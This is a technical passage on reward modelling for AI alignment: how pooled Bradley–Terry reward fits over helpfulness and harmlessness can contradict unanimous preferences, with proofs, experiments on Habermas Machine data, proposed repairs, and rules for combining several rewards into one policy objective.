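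Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with a single voter and an explicit limit, to separate the effect of the budget from that of disagreement. Here is a version with numbers. The voter is $(0.5, 1)$, and three responses have features $p = (1,0)$, $q = (0,0)$ and $s = (-0.01, 0.01)$. The voter scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.005, and so prefers $s$ to $q$. Without a limit, a large multiple of the voter's own vector would fit all three comparisons almost perfectly.

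If $\theta$ must have length 1, the best $\theta$ is very close to $(1,0)$. Two of the three comparisons are between $p$ and a response near the origin, and the loss on both falls as $\theta_1$ rises. The third comparison hardly affects the loss. This $\theta$ gives $s$ a score of about −0.01 and $q$ a score of 0, so the reward ranks $q$ above $s$, contradicting the only voter. Developers often penalise large parameters to stop a model from overfitting, and such a penalty can have the same effect.

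### More flexible reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that replacing the linear reward with a nonlinear one is not enough to solve this problem if the reward's flexibility is fixed in advance. Their results apply to strictly convex, differentiable losses that are bounded below and increase at zero, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

Their first result is that, for any degree $d$, there are responses and voters for which the best polynomial reward of degree at most $d$ violates unanimity. Two features, $x$ and $y$, are enough to show this. One voter, with two-thirds of the votes, cares only about $x$, and the other cares only about $y$. They disagree on every pair of responses except one.

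The proof first scores the responses without using their features. It gives the two responses in the undisputed pair the same score and derives the best scores for all the others. It then defines features so that the reward $-x-y$ produces exactly those scores. This reward gives both criteria a negative weight, yet it agrees with the majority voter on every disputed pair, because from one response to the next $y$ falls by more than $x$ rises.

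To rule out every other polynomial, the proof places the responses on $d$ parallel lines, with $d+1$ on each, and puts the undisputed pair at the origin, off the lines. If another polynomial of degree $d$ also produced the best scores, its difference from $-x-y$ would be zero at $d+1$ points on each line. The difference has degree at most $d$, so it would be zero along every line. A polynomial of degree at most $d$ that is zero on $d$ parallel lines and at a point outside them is zero everywhere, so $-x-y$ is the only optimum.

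The last step of the proof is to move one of the two responses at the origin to $(\delta, \delta)$, where $\delta$ is tiny. Both voters now prefer it to the one still at the origin. But the best polynomial is still close to $-x-y$, so the moved response scores about $2\delta$ lower than the other.

The second result covers neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line, so the reward is a surface of flat pieces that meet along creases, one crease per unit. For every number of units $d \geq 2$, there is a limit on the size of the network's parameters and a set of responses for which the best network violates unanimity.

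This proof follows the same plan. It constructs a network with parallel creases whose surface gets steeper from one strip to the next, and arranges the responses so that this network produces the best possible scores. Each strip contains enough responses that at least three must lie on the same flat piece of any rival network with $d$ units. Three points that are not in a line determine a plane, so the rival must have the same slope there. Matching all $d$ slopes uses every unit, so the rival cannot bend its surface near the undisputed pair. Moving one response of that pair by $(\delta, 2\delta)$ then improves it on both criteria but lowers its reward by about $3\delta$.

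Both proofs first fix the polynomial's degree or the network's number of units, then choose data on which that reward model fails, so they do not show that a large network fails on a given dataset. With enough units, a network can give any finite set of responses the scores that best fit the comparisons, and the Borda result then applies if all pairs are equally frequent. The datasets in the proofs also grow quickly as the reward model becomes more flexible. The polynomial construction uses 112 responses for degree 10. The network construction uses 27 responses for two units but about 1.5 million for 100 units, with comparisons between all of them. Smaller sets may be enough, but the proofs do not provide them.

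Modern reward models are transformers, which are far deeper than the networks in these proofs. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that similar failures exist for networks of any fixed depth and width on top of fixed embeddings, and for transformers of any fixed architecture.

### From a misranked pair to a dominated policy

A reward model can misrank two responses without harming the policy. In the four-response example, $a$ has the highest learned reward, so a policy that maximises the reward always gives $a$. That policy is admissible because $a$ is the most helpful of the four. The order of $c$ and $c'$ does not affect this policy while $a$ is available.

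The reward model's preference for $c$ over $c'$ matters on a prompt where these are the only two responses available. The policy that maximises reward then gives $c$, although giving $c'$ would be better on both criteria. The same can happen if the language model never produces anything like $a$ or $b$ during training, because the reward model then ranks only responses like $c$ and $c'$.

A small change to the example puts a dominated response at the very top. Instead of adding a near-copy of $c$, add a near-copy of $a$ with features $(2-\varepsilon,\ 1+1.5\varepsilon)$ and call it $a'$. It beats $a$ by $0.5\varepsilon$ on helpfulness and by $\varepsilon$ on harmlessness. With the same voters, the fitted vector is now about $(0.64, -0.20)$, and the scores are:

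| Response | Learned reward |
|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.08 |
| $a'$ | $1.08 - 0.93\varepsilon$ |
| $b$ | 0.44 |
| $c$ | 0 |

The policy that maximises this reward always gives $a$, although always giving $a'$ would be better on both criteria. A weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness with positive weights could not lead to this choice. The fitted reward is −0.20 times helpfulness minus 0.83 times harmlessness. As in the polynomial proof, both weights are negative even though the reward agrees with the majority on every disputed pair.

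### Are the differences too small to matter?

These examples require the dominated response to be only slightly worse than its rival. With complete data, the fit prefers $c$ to $c'$ only while $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.011. Above that, the unanimous comparisons of $c$ and $c'$ have enough influence to correct the order. The reward for $c$ exceeds that for $c'$ by at most about 0.0004 points, a predicted preference of 50.01%. In the version with $a'$, the reversal persists until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.07. The loss on the training responses themselves is therefore close to negligible.

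A linear reward depends only on the difference between two responses' features, so if it misranks two responses that differ slightly, it also misranks new responses that differ much more in the same direction. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore extend the unanimity axiom from the responses in the training data to every direction in the feature space. Suppose the reward model from the first example compares two new responses whose features differ by $(-1, 1.5)$. One is better by 0.5 on helpfulness and by 1 on harmlessness, but its reward is 0.14 lower.

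Policy optimisation can magnify such a gap. If the reference model gives each of these two responses half the time and the KL penalty coefficient is $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives the worse response 81% of the time. With $\beta = 0.001$, the value Anthropic used in 2022, it would give the worse response practically every time.

Missing comparisons also make larger reversals possible. If the four-response data contain no direct comparisons of $c$ and $c'$, the reward model still gives $c$ a reward about 0.03 higher when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, even though $c'$ is better by 0.25 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness. Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of all possible pairs, so they will omit most of the pairs on which the criteria agree.

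### Are the embeddings really fixed?

Developers often build a reward model by adding a small linear layer to a language model's final hidden state, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. If they train only this layer, the reward is linear in fixed features and Ge and colleagues' theorem applies directly. If they train the whole network, the features also change, and training could move $c$ and $c'$ apart until the reward ranked them correctly. It is not known whether training would do this, and Hollender and Kraiczy's conjecture about transformers suggests only that it would still fail on some datasets.

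Two features are unusually few even for fixed embeddings, which in practice have hundreds or thousands. Nasipuri and colleagues show that with $d$ features, a linear reward can produce any ranking of up to $d+1$ responses whose features aren't specially aligned. For such responses, the linear fit can match any set of score differences, just as an unrestricted one can, so it respects unanimity when the data are complete and all pairs are equally frequent. Violations of the kind in the theorem therefore require more than $d+1$ responses or specially aligned features. The first condition is easy to meet, because preference datasets commonly contain tens of thousands of responses.

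### How often it happens with real judgements

The theorems show that violations can occur on data chosen to produce them, not that they are common. Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a linear Bradley–Terry fit reverses unanimous judgements by real people. They used data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people ranked four statements, written by a language model, on a question they were discussing. They tested 500 questions at a time, with 2,000 statements in total, and represented each question and statement by 768 features from a fixed, general-purpose text embedding.

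The fitted reward reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed, with a spread of 0.53 percentage points, and 22.71% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed. The overall rate of 17.51% implies that about a quarter of all pairs were unanimous. In a sample of 500 questions, that is roughly 17 reversals among some 760 unanimous pairs. All these pairs were in the training data, so the reward model was trained on the unanimous verdicts it reversed.

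Reversals became more frequent when the team compressed the embeddings to fewer features:

| Number of features | Unanimous pairs reversed (%) |
|---|---|
| 768 | 2.24 |
| 500 | 3.34 |
| 250 | 6.29 |
| 150 | 8.34 |

We would expect this if the reversals come from the reward's limited flexibility, but the experiment does not isolate the mechanism in the theorem. Real people's rankings need not be linear in the features, so for some pairs, no linear reward may have been able to satisfy everybody. The team also limited each component of $\theta$ to between −1 and 1, an explicit budget like the one in the single-voter example, and stopped the optimiser after at most 100 steps. With all 768 features, however, a linear reward fitted by a different method under the same limit reversed only 0.44% of unanimous pairs, so most of the reversals were avoidable.

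The 2.24% figure is hard to apply to an assistant trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. The voters were five people with opinions on a public question rather than two criteria, and the embedding came from a model not trained to predict preferences. A reward model trained end to end might produce fewer reversals on the pairs in its data. But policy optimisation searches for responses with unusually high rewards, so even a low rate of reversals among ordinary pairs could matter if the search finds where they occur.

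## How can a learned reward be made to respect unanimous judgements?

The most direct fix is to train a separate reward model for each criterion and add up their scores with positive weights. Researchers have also proposed fixes for rewards trained on pooled comparisons, but these have narrower guarantees. With only two criteria, some of them rank responses solely by the criterion with more comparisons.

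### One reward model per criterion

If the reward model for each criterion scores response $a$ above response $b$, any positively weighted sum of those scores also ranks $a$ above $b$. The combined reward therefore respects unanimity among the estimated criteria, but not necessarily among the true ones. If the helpfulness model misranks a pair, the sum may misrank it too.

This repair works on the four-response example, where both criteria rank $c'$ above $c$ but the pooled linear fit ranks $c$ higher. A large multiple of a criterion's own vector brings the total loss on that criterion's comparisons close to zero, whereas a reward that misranks or ties any pair has a loss of at least $\log 2$ on that pair. Both separate models therefore rank $c'$ above $c$, and so does any sum of the two with positive weights. A strong penalty on large parameters could bring the error back, because limiting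 $\theta$ can reverse rankings even with a single voter.

How many new labels are needed depends on how the developer collected the data. Judging every pair on two criteria takes twice as many judgements as judging it once, but each criterion can be judged on different pairs. Anthropic's workers compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness separately in 2022, so training a separate reward model on each set would have required no new labels, though each model would have learned from only part of the data. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that AI judges can easily score the same pair against several principles. If people only said which response was better overall, however, the developer cannot tell which criterion decided each comparison.

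The developer also has to choose the weights, whereas pooling sets them implicitly. Bradley–Terry scores make this harder because they measure how much annotators agree, not how important a difference is. If annotators agree more often about harmlessness than about helpfulness, the harmlessness scores will be further apart, and equal weights will favour harmlessness.

When thousands of voters each judge a few pairs, training one reward model per voter is impractical, so the developer has to pool their data.

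### Counting majorities instead of votes

Ge and colleagues first try a loss that counts each pair once, in the direction that most voters prefer:

$$L_{\text{maj}}(\theta) = \sum_{a \neq b} \mathbb{1}[\text{most voters prefer } a \text{ to } b]\;\ell\big(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big)$$

They prove that if a linear reward can produce the complete majority ranking, minimising this loss returns that ranking. In the four-response example, this gives the ranking $a, b, c', c$, which puts $c'$ back above $c$.

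Xiao and colleagues took a similar approach in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025). As Nasipuri and colleagues describe it, the method weights the Bradley–Terry loss by majority verdicts and places no restriction on the scores. The resulting reward ranks responses by their *Copeland score*, the number of other responses each one beats in a majority vote. This ranking respects unanimity because if everybody prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ beats $b$ and everything that $b$ beats.

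Ge and colleagues prove that if the reward must be linear, no rule that uses only majority verdicts can always respect unanimity. Their proof uses nine responses with four features. Four of the responses, $u_1$ to $u_4$, have the value 1 on one feature and 0 on the rest. Another four have −1 in place of 1. The ninth, $c^*$, has the value 0.2 on every feature.

Most voters prefer $c^*$ to each of the other responses, but no linear reward can rank it first. The reward of $c^*$ is one-fifth of the sum of the four components of $\theta$, so it is at most four-fifths of the largest absolute value among them. One of the other eight responses has a reward equal to that largest absolute value.

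Some response therefore has to rank above $c^*$. For each of the eight candidates, Ge and colleagues construct five voters who all prefer $c^*$ to it, and they do this without changing any majority verdict. A rule that uses only those verdicts gives the same ranking for all these groups of voters, so it violates unanimity in at least one of them. This is the group in which everybody prefers $c^*$ to $u_1$ (all five voters put the four negative responses last):

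| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $u_2$ | $c^*$ | $u_1$ | $u_3$ | $u_4$ |
| 1 | $u_3$ | $c^*$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_4$ |
| 1 | $u_3$ | $c^*$ | $u_2$ | $u_4$ | $u_1$ |
| 2 | $u_4$ | $c^*$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ |

*Differential Voting* (2026) develops smooth losses that approximate Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with individual voters. Smooth losses are easier to train with, but the learned reward can still violate unanimous judgements. Copeland's rule uses only majority verdicts, and Ge and colleagues show that Kemeny's rule also no longer guarantees agreement with unanimous judgements when its output must be linear.

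### Filling the ranking place by place

Ge and colleagues' own solution also takes the unanimous pairs into account. They call it *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, and it works as follows:

1. Calculate every response's Copeland score.
2. Require every unanimously preferred response to rank above its rival.
3. Give first place to the response with the highest Copeland score that some linear reward can put there while meeting this requirement.
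4. Keep that place fixed and fill second place in the same way, then third, until the ranking is complete.

For the five voters in the table, $c^*$ has a Copeland score of 8, $u_1$ and $u_2$ have 6 each, and $u_3$ and $u_4$ have 5 each. No linear reward can put $c^*$ first, and $u_1$ cannot come first because everybody prefers $c^*$ to it. The rule therefore puts $u_2$ first, which is possible because the voter in the top row has a linear ranking that starts with $u_2$. It then puts $c^*$ second and $u_1$ third.

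The rule tests whether a response can take a given place by looking for a $\theta$ that gives each required winner at least one point more than its rival. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The one-point margin is arbitrary, since multiplying $\theta$ by a large enough number raises any smaller lead to one point.

The rule respects unanimity, and it returns the complete majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it. It puts a response first if most voters do, and a winning response stays first if a voter moves it up in their ranking. But if two groups of voters separately lead to the same ranking, merging them can lead to a different one.

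These guarantees assume that each voter's ranking can be reproduced by some linear reward. Any such reward respects all the unanimous pairs, so the rule always has at least one ranking available. Without the assumption, there may be no such ranking, and Nasipuri and colleagues note that the rule then returns nothing. They add that a developer cannot test the assumption without collecting complete rankings. The rule can also be slow, since 2,000 responses would require about two million linear programs in the worst case.

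The developer can run the rule without complete rankings, using only the majority verdicts and the pairs on which everyone agrees. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from samples, which is easy for majorities but harder for unanimity, because a single dissenter outside the sample breaks it.

The guarantee also covers only the responses in the data. In the four-response example, the vector $(1, 0.7)$ correctly ranks the responses $a, b, c', c$. But suppose one new response differs from another by $(-1, 1.2)$. It is better by 0.2 on helpfulness and by 1 on harmlessness, yet its reward is 0.16 lower.

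Majority rules have a more basic drawback when the voters are helpfulness and harmlessness. If 70% of the judgements concern helpfulness, helpfulness decides every disagreement, so the majority ranking is the helpfulness ranking. Ge and colleagues' rule then returns that ranking, which respects unanimity but gives harmlessness no influence on the order. Majorities are more informative with many voters, or with at least three criteria of similar weight.

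### Small corrections to each response

Nasipuri and colleagues let the reward depart slightly from a linear function. Each response $c$ gets its own correction $s_c$, so that its reward is $\theta \cdot x_c + s_c$. They then look for the smallest total correction that puts the responses in an acceptable order:

$$\min_{\theta,\, s} \; \sum_c |s_c| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \cdot (x_a - x_b) + s_a - s_b \geq \eta \;\text{ for every pair } (a,b) \text{ in } P$$

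Here $\eta$ is a small required lead, and each component of $\theta$ must lie between −1 and 1. Without that limit, if a linear reward could order all the pairs correctly, even by tiny leads, scaling up $\theta$ could make the corrections unnecessary.

The set $P$ contains all the unanimous pairs and most of the majority pairs. Some majority pairs may have to be left out because majorities can form cycles, in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$. To break the cycles, Nasipuri and colleagues order the responses by how many majority votes they lose, fewest first, and drop the pairs that contradict this order. In a unanimous pair, the preferred response always loses fewer votes than the other, so no unanimous pair is dropped.

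The program needs no assumption about the voters. It always has a solution, because the corrections could produce the order even if $\theta$ were zero. But policy optimisation has to score new responses, which have no corrections, so only $\theta$ is usable in practice.

Minimising the total correction does not necessarily give the best $\theta$. In one of Nasipuri and colleagues' examples, four responses have a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and one voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3. With a required lead of 1, the smallest total correction is 3.03. The corresponding $\theta$ is slightly negative and, without the corrections, reverses four of the six pairs, while any positive $\theta$ would reverse only two.

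Their second program therefore adds a charge for whatever the linear part gets wrong:

$$\min_{\theta,\, s,\, u} \; \sum_c |s_c| + \lambda \sum_{(a,b) \in P} u_{ab}, \qquad u_{ab} \geq \eta - \theta \cdot (x_a - x_b), \quad u_{ab} \geq 0$$

The earlier constraints still apply. The number $u_{ab}$ is the amount by which $\theta$ alone falls short of the required lead, and the penalty $\lambda$ sets how heavily that shortfall counts. With $\lambda = 30$, the example yields a positive $\theta$ that reverses two pairs, and the total correction rises to 4.95. Penalizing the number of reversals instead of their size would match the goal more closely, but it would require whole-number variables, which make the program too hard to solve efficiently.

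Nasipuri and colleagues tested this program on the Habermas Machine rankings, again with samples of 500 questions. The figures are the percentages of pairs that $\theta$ reversed without the help of corrections. "All pairs" means all those in $P$:

| Number of features | Unanimous pairs, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs, program | All pairs, Bradley–Terry | All pairs, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
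| 768 | 2.24 | 0.44 | 17.51 | 1.39 |
| 500 | 3.34 | 5.07 | 20.50 | 13.31 |
| 250 | 6.29 | 8.04 | 23.91 | 20.60 |
| 150 | 8.34 | 9.26 | 25.71 | 23.48 |

With all 768 features, the program cut reversals of unanimous pairs by four-fifths. It took about 12 minutes, compared with 50 for the Bradley–Terry fit. Without the penalty, the program reversed 0.65% of unanimous pairs and 1.59% of all pairs, so most of the improvement did not depend on the penalty.

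With fewer features, the program still reversed fewer pairs overall but more of the unanimous ones. This is probably because it penalizes a shortfall equally whether the voters were unanimous or split three to two, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss counts every vote. A higher penalty for unanimous pairs might correct this.

All these percentages measure agreement with the comparisons that the program received, not with judgements of new statements. The reward had 768 adjustable numbers to order 500 groups of four statements, so some of the close fit may be memorisation. The jump from 1.39% to 13.31% when the number of features fell to 500 is consistent with memorisation. The results also favour the program somewhat, because the Bradley–Terry optimiser had to stop after 100 steps.

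### Changing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. The direction of the difference between two responses' features determines which response a linear voter prefers, and the length of that difference affects how strongly the comparison influences the fit.

A linear fit provably respects unanimity if the comparisons point in all directions equally often and have the same length. The proof also requires that at least two voters differ in direction and that the loss be convex, differentiable, bounded below, never decreasing, and increasing at zero. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions. The guarantee covers every pair of responses, including pairs not in the data.

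The proof is geometric. Because the data look the same from every angle, a voter's loss depends only on the length of $\theta$ and on the angle between $\theta$ and the voter's vector $v_i$. For a given length, a smaller angle means a smaller loss. Now suppose that all the voters like some direction $x$ of length 1, but the fitted reward scores it negatively, so that $\theta \cdot x < 0$. Hollender and Kraiczy rotate $\theta$ towards $x$ until it is closer to every voter. A reflection also works and is easier to check:

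$$\theta' = \theta - 2(\theta \cdot x)\,x, \qquad \theta' \cdot v_i = \theta \cdot v_i - 2(\theta \cdot x)(x \cdot v_i) > \theta \cdot v_i$$

The reflected vector has the same length as $\theta$ and a smaller angle to every voter, so its loss is lower and $\theta$ was not the best fit. If $\theta \cdot x$ is exactly zero, we can replace $x$ with a slightly different direction that every voter likes and whose dot product with $\theta$ is negative.

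With the Bradley–Terry loss, we can say exactly where the fitted vector points. The loss on a comparison in which the preferred response leads by $t$ is

$$\log(1+e^{-t}) = -\frac{t}{2} + \log\left(e^{t/2} + e^{-t/2}\right)$$

The last term is unchanged if $t$ changes sign, so it does not depend on which response the voter prefers. Averaged over all directions, it depends only on the length of $\theta$. The voters therefore influence the direction of $\theta$ only through the term $-t/2$. This term is smallest when $\theta$ points along $\sum_i w_i \hat v_i$, where $w_i$ is voter $i$'s share of the judgements and $\hat v_i$ is voter $i$'s vector scaled to length 1. With this kind of data, pooling is equivalent to linear scalarisation with positive weights.

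For the voters in the four-response example, the sum is about $(0.195, 0.495)$. This reward ranks $c'$ above $c$ by a margin proportional to $0.55\varepsilon$ and, unlike the majority rules, gives both criteria some influence. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fit can still contradict a consistent majority ranking, but they doubt that this is a fault. With two voters, a rule that followed the majority would switch abruptly from one voter's ranking to the other's as their shares crossed 50%.

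The fit can violate unanimity even when the comparisons point in all directions equally often, if their lengths vary with direction. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with two features and two voters, in which the lengths trace an ellipse. The violation is possible because the last term of the loss then favours some directions of $\theta$ over others. Lengths that vary at random do not cause this problem if they are independent of both the direction and the voter.

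Developers can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its own length before calculating the loss. In the four-response example, this alone corrects the reversal. The fitted vector becomes about $(-0.06, 1.98)$, which is 1.98 times helpfulness plus 2.04 times harmlessness. The comparison of $c'$ with $c$, which previously had almost no influence, now counts as much as any other. However, the reward scores $b$ slightly higher than $a$, although 70% of judgements favoured $a$. Scaling up tiny differences could also cause problems with real data, where the difference between two nearly identical responses may be mostly noise.

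Spreading the directions evenly is harder. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for the directions that dominate the data, then giving the rare ones more weight or collecting more comparisons there, but they do not establish how many comparisons would be enough. The meaning of "evenly" is also unclear, since multiplying one feature by 10 changes which datasets count as uniform. If the developer trains the whole network, comparisons that start out evenly spread may not stay that way.

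### Richer features

Giving the reward model more features may also help. In the Habermas Machine test, the more features the Bradley–Terry fit had, the fewer unanimous pairs it reversed.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* argues that richer features also have a drawback. It splits a reward model's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor of every comparison, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical, and it shrinks as features are added. The agreement cost comes from majority cycles, which no single score can reproduce, and extra features can expose more of these cycles.

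Its example has three responses with features $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Two-thirds of voters prefer the first to the second, two-thirds the second to the third, and two-thirds the third to the first. A reward model that uses only the first feature must give the first and third responses the same score. A model that uses both features can give all three different scores, but no scores can match all three majority preferences, because those preferences form a cycle.

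In this example, the best reward gives all three responses the same score in either case, so the second feature only moves the loss from one part to the other. Adding a feature never raises the lowest loss a reward model can reach on its training comparisons, because the model can ignore the feature. In the paper's experiments, however, total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, presumably because of imperfect fitting or the limits that the theory places on score differences. The paper also proves that training the features and the reward together is not guaranteed to find the best compromise.

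Majority cycles do not prevent a learned reward from respecting unanimous judgements. Unanimous judgements cannot form a cycle, because each voter would then have to hold a circular ranking. With only two criteria of unequal weight, majority judgements cannot form a cycle either.

### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Where unanimity is guaranteed | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
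| Separate reward models | All pairs on which the estimated criteria agree | The data record the criterion behind each comparison | A dataset and a weight for each criterion |
| Majority-weighted loss (Xiao and colleagues) | Responses in the data | Any response can have any score | No guidance on new responses |
| Leximax Copeland | Responses in the data | Each voter's ranking is linear | Many linear programs |
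| Corrections | Responses in the data, with corrections included | None about the voters | No guarantee for the part that scores new responses |
| Uniform comparisons | All pairs | Voters are linear, and length is independent of direction | Collecting or reweighting data |

For an assistant with a few named criteria, the strongest option is to train a separate reward model for each one. Identifying unanimous pairs requires a judgement on every criterion, and a developer who has those judgements can already train the separate models. The repairs for pooled data are more useful when the judgements come from a large group of people.

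Separate reward models are also the only repair in the table with an established record in training full language models, as in Safe RLHF. Ge et al. and Hollender and Kraiczy give proofs but no experiments on language models. Nasipuri et al. did not train a policy on their fitted rewards, so it is not known whether fewer reversals among the training pairs would lead to a better assistant.

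## Which other rules for combining rewards avoid dominated policies?

A developer with a separate reward model for each criterion can combine the scores in ways other than adding them up. When applied to a policy's average scores, any rule that strictly increases in every criterion selects only admissible policies. But training usually applies the rule to each response, and most rules other than weighted sums can then select a strictly dominated policy.

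### The monotonicity test

Let $f(v)$ be an aggregation rule that turns a value vector $v$ into one number, and suppose the developer chooses the available policy with the largest $f(V(\pi))$. The rule is *strictly increasing* if $f$ rises whenever at least one value rises and none falls. Roijers and colleagues consider this a minimal requirement and find it hard to think of a sensible rule that violates it.

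Maximising any combination rule that is strictly increasing in each reward yields only undominated policies. The proof is the same as for weighted sums. It requires exact maximisation, and a KL penalty can break the guarantee.

Some rules are guaranteed to rise only when *every* value rises. They never select a strictly dominated policy, but they can select a dominated one if it ties for first place. If a rule is only guaranteed not to fall when values rise, even a strictly dominated policy may tie for first place. For example, a constant rule never falls, and every policy maximises it.

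If a rule's score never falls when a reward rises, developers can prevent the rule from selecting a dominated policy by breaking ties with a weighted sum of the rewards in which every weight is positive. A policy that dominated the winner would score at least as high under the original rule, so it would tie with the winner and then win the tiebreak because its weighted sum is larger.

### Five rules applied to averages

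The table applies three rules to the four assistants from earlier. A shortfall is how far an assistant scores below the best score on a criterion, which is 90 for helpfulness and 80 for harmlessness.

| Assistant | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Lower score | Larger shortfall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 2,700 |
| Birch | 60 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 4,800 |
| Cedar | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 3,000 |
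| Elm | 60 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 3,000 |

**The worst-criterion rule** maximises the lower of the two scores, which here selects Birch. But an assistant that scored 60 on both criteria would tie with Birch, although Birch dominates it. The lexicographic version of the rule breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, and so on. It selects only admissible policies, because if we sort each policy's scores from lowest to highest, a dominating policy has the higher score at the first place where its list differs from that of the policy it dominates. Both versions treat a point of helpfulness as equal to a point of harmlessness, so the scales have to be comparable.

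**Tchebycheff scalarisation** minimises the largest weighted shortfall. With equal weights, Birch and Elm tie at 30, so the rule may return Elm even though Birch dominates it. Qiu and colleagues prove that with positive weights every minimiser is weakly admissible, and a unique minimiser is admissible. Roijers and colleagues give a version that adds a small multiple of the sum of all the shortfalls, which makes the rule strictly increasing. With a multiple of 0.01, Birch's total is 30.3 and Elm's is 30.6, so the rule chooses Birch.

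Tchebycheff scalarisation can also select policies in dents in the front when policies have to be deterministic. For example, the partial answer to the borderline request scores 0.4 on both criteria, and no weighted sum selects it. Tchebycheff scalarisation with equal weights does, because the partial answer's largest shortfall from (1, 1) is 0.6, compared with 1 for both the full answer and the refusal. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner with a similar choice, who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the poorer site because it partly satisfies two sets of clients, even if no prices for the minerals would justify that choice.

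**The product rule**, which economists call Nash welfare, multiplies the scores together. It is strictly increasing as long as every score is positive. Scores of zero can cause ties. For example, (0, 50) and (0, 80) both have a product of zero, but neither can win if some available policy scores above zero on everything. Negative scores are a more serious problem, because a policy scoring (−5, −5) gets a product of 25 and beats one scoring (4, 4), which gets 16. Reward models often output negative scores, so the developer first has to choose a zero point. The units do not matter, because multiplying all the helpfulness scores by 10 multiplies every product by 10 and leaves the order unchanged.

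If policies can randomise, the policy with the largest product also maximises a weighted sum whose weights are proportional to $1/V_i$. For Birch, these weights are about 0.57 on helpfulness and 0.43 on harmlessness. The developer doesn't have to choose them because the product rule determines them. Maximising the product may require the policy to randomise. If the only responses are a full answer that scores (1, 0) and a refusal that scores (0, 1), always giving the same response yields a product of zero, while giving each half the time yields 0.25. Luo and Pappas prove that with $K$ criteria, mixing at most $K$ deterministic policies is enough to reach the optimum of any strictly increasing rule.

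**Strict priority** maximises harmlessness and uses helpfulness only to break ties. The policy it chooses is never dominated, because a dominating policy would be either more harmless or equally harmless and more helpful, so the rule would have chosen that one instead. But the chosen policy may be useless. An assistant that refuses everything and scores 0 for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness would beat one that scores 95 and 99.

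*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that, apart from a few degenerate cases, no single reward based on the current situation and action can rank policies the same way as strict priority or the worst-criterion rule. A weighted sum can still select the same top policy as strict priority if there are finitely many policies and the weight on harmlessness is large enough.

**A harmlessness limit** selects the most helpful policy among those whose average harmlessness reaches some minimum. With a limit of 50, Birch and Elm tie at 60 on helpfulness. As with the other rules, a dominated policy can win only through a tie, and breaking ties by harmlessness prevents this. Roijers and colleagues point out that a constraint takes priority over the ordinary objectives, so a policy scoring 5 on helpfulness and 50 on harmlessness beats one scoring 95 on helpfulness and 49.9 on harmlessness.

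Safe RLHF trains under a limit of this kind. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) develops another method for language models. It maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. The thesis also gives a condition on the thresholds that guarantees the solution is Pareto optimal.

### Applying a rule to each response

Policy optimisation normally needs a reward for each response. A developer who wants to use the rule $f$ therefore tends to apply it to the scores of single responses and maximise the average result:

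$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(r_1(x,y),\, r_2(x,y))\,] \quad \text{instead of} \quad f\big(V_1(\pi),\, V_2(\pi)\big)$$

For a weighted sum the two are the same. For other rules they can lead to very different policies. Suppose that two prompts are equally common and each allows a balanced response and a lopsided one, with helpfulness listed first:

| Prompt | Balanced response | Product | Lopsided response | Product |
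|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 2) | 4 | (6, 0.5) | 3 |
| Second | (2, 2) | 4 | (0.5, 6) | 3 |

If the developer applies the product rule to each response, the policy gives the balanced response to both prompts and averages (2, 2). Giving the lopsided response to both would average (3.25, 3.25), so the chosen policy is strictly dominated. If the developer instead applied the product rule to the averages, the lopsided policy would be chosen, because its product is 10.56 and the balanced policy's is 4.

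The product rule is strictly increasing on these scores, so it never prefers a dominated response to the one that dominates it. The loss occurs because the rule trades the criteria against each other at inconsistent rates, as happens when weights change from prompt to prompt.

The worst-criterion rule also selects the balanced response on both prompts, as does maximising helpfulness while banning responses that score below 1 on harmlessness. Strict priority is an exception because, if the policy can choose freely on each prompt, applying the rule to each prompt gives the same result as applying it to the averages. Picking the most harmless response every time gives the highest possible average harmlessness, and breaking ties by helpfulness gives the highest average helpfulness consistent with that.

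Applying the product rule to averages is harder, because the reward for a response then depends on the policy's other responses. One solution is to estimate the current averages during training and weight criterion $i$ by $1/V_i$, updating the weights as the averages change. At any moment, the weights are the same for every prompt. In the example, the balanced policy has equal averages, so the criteria get equal weights. The lopsided responses have the larger sum, 6.5 against 4, so training moves towards them.

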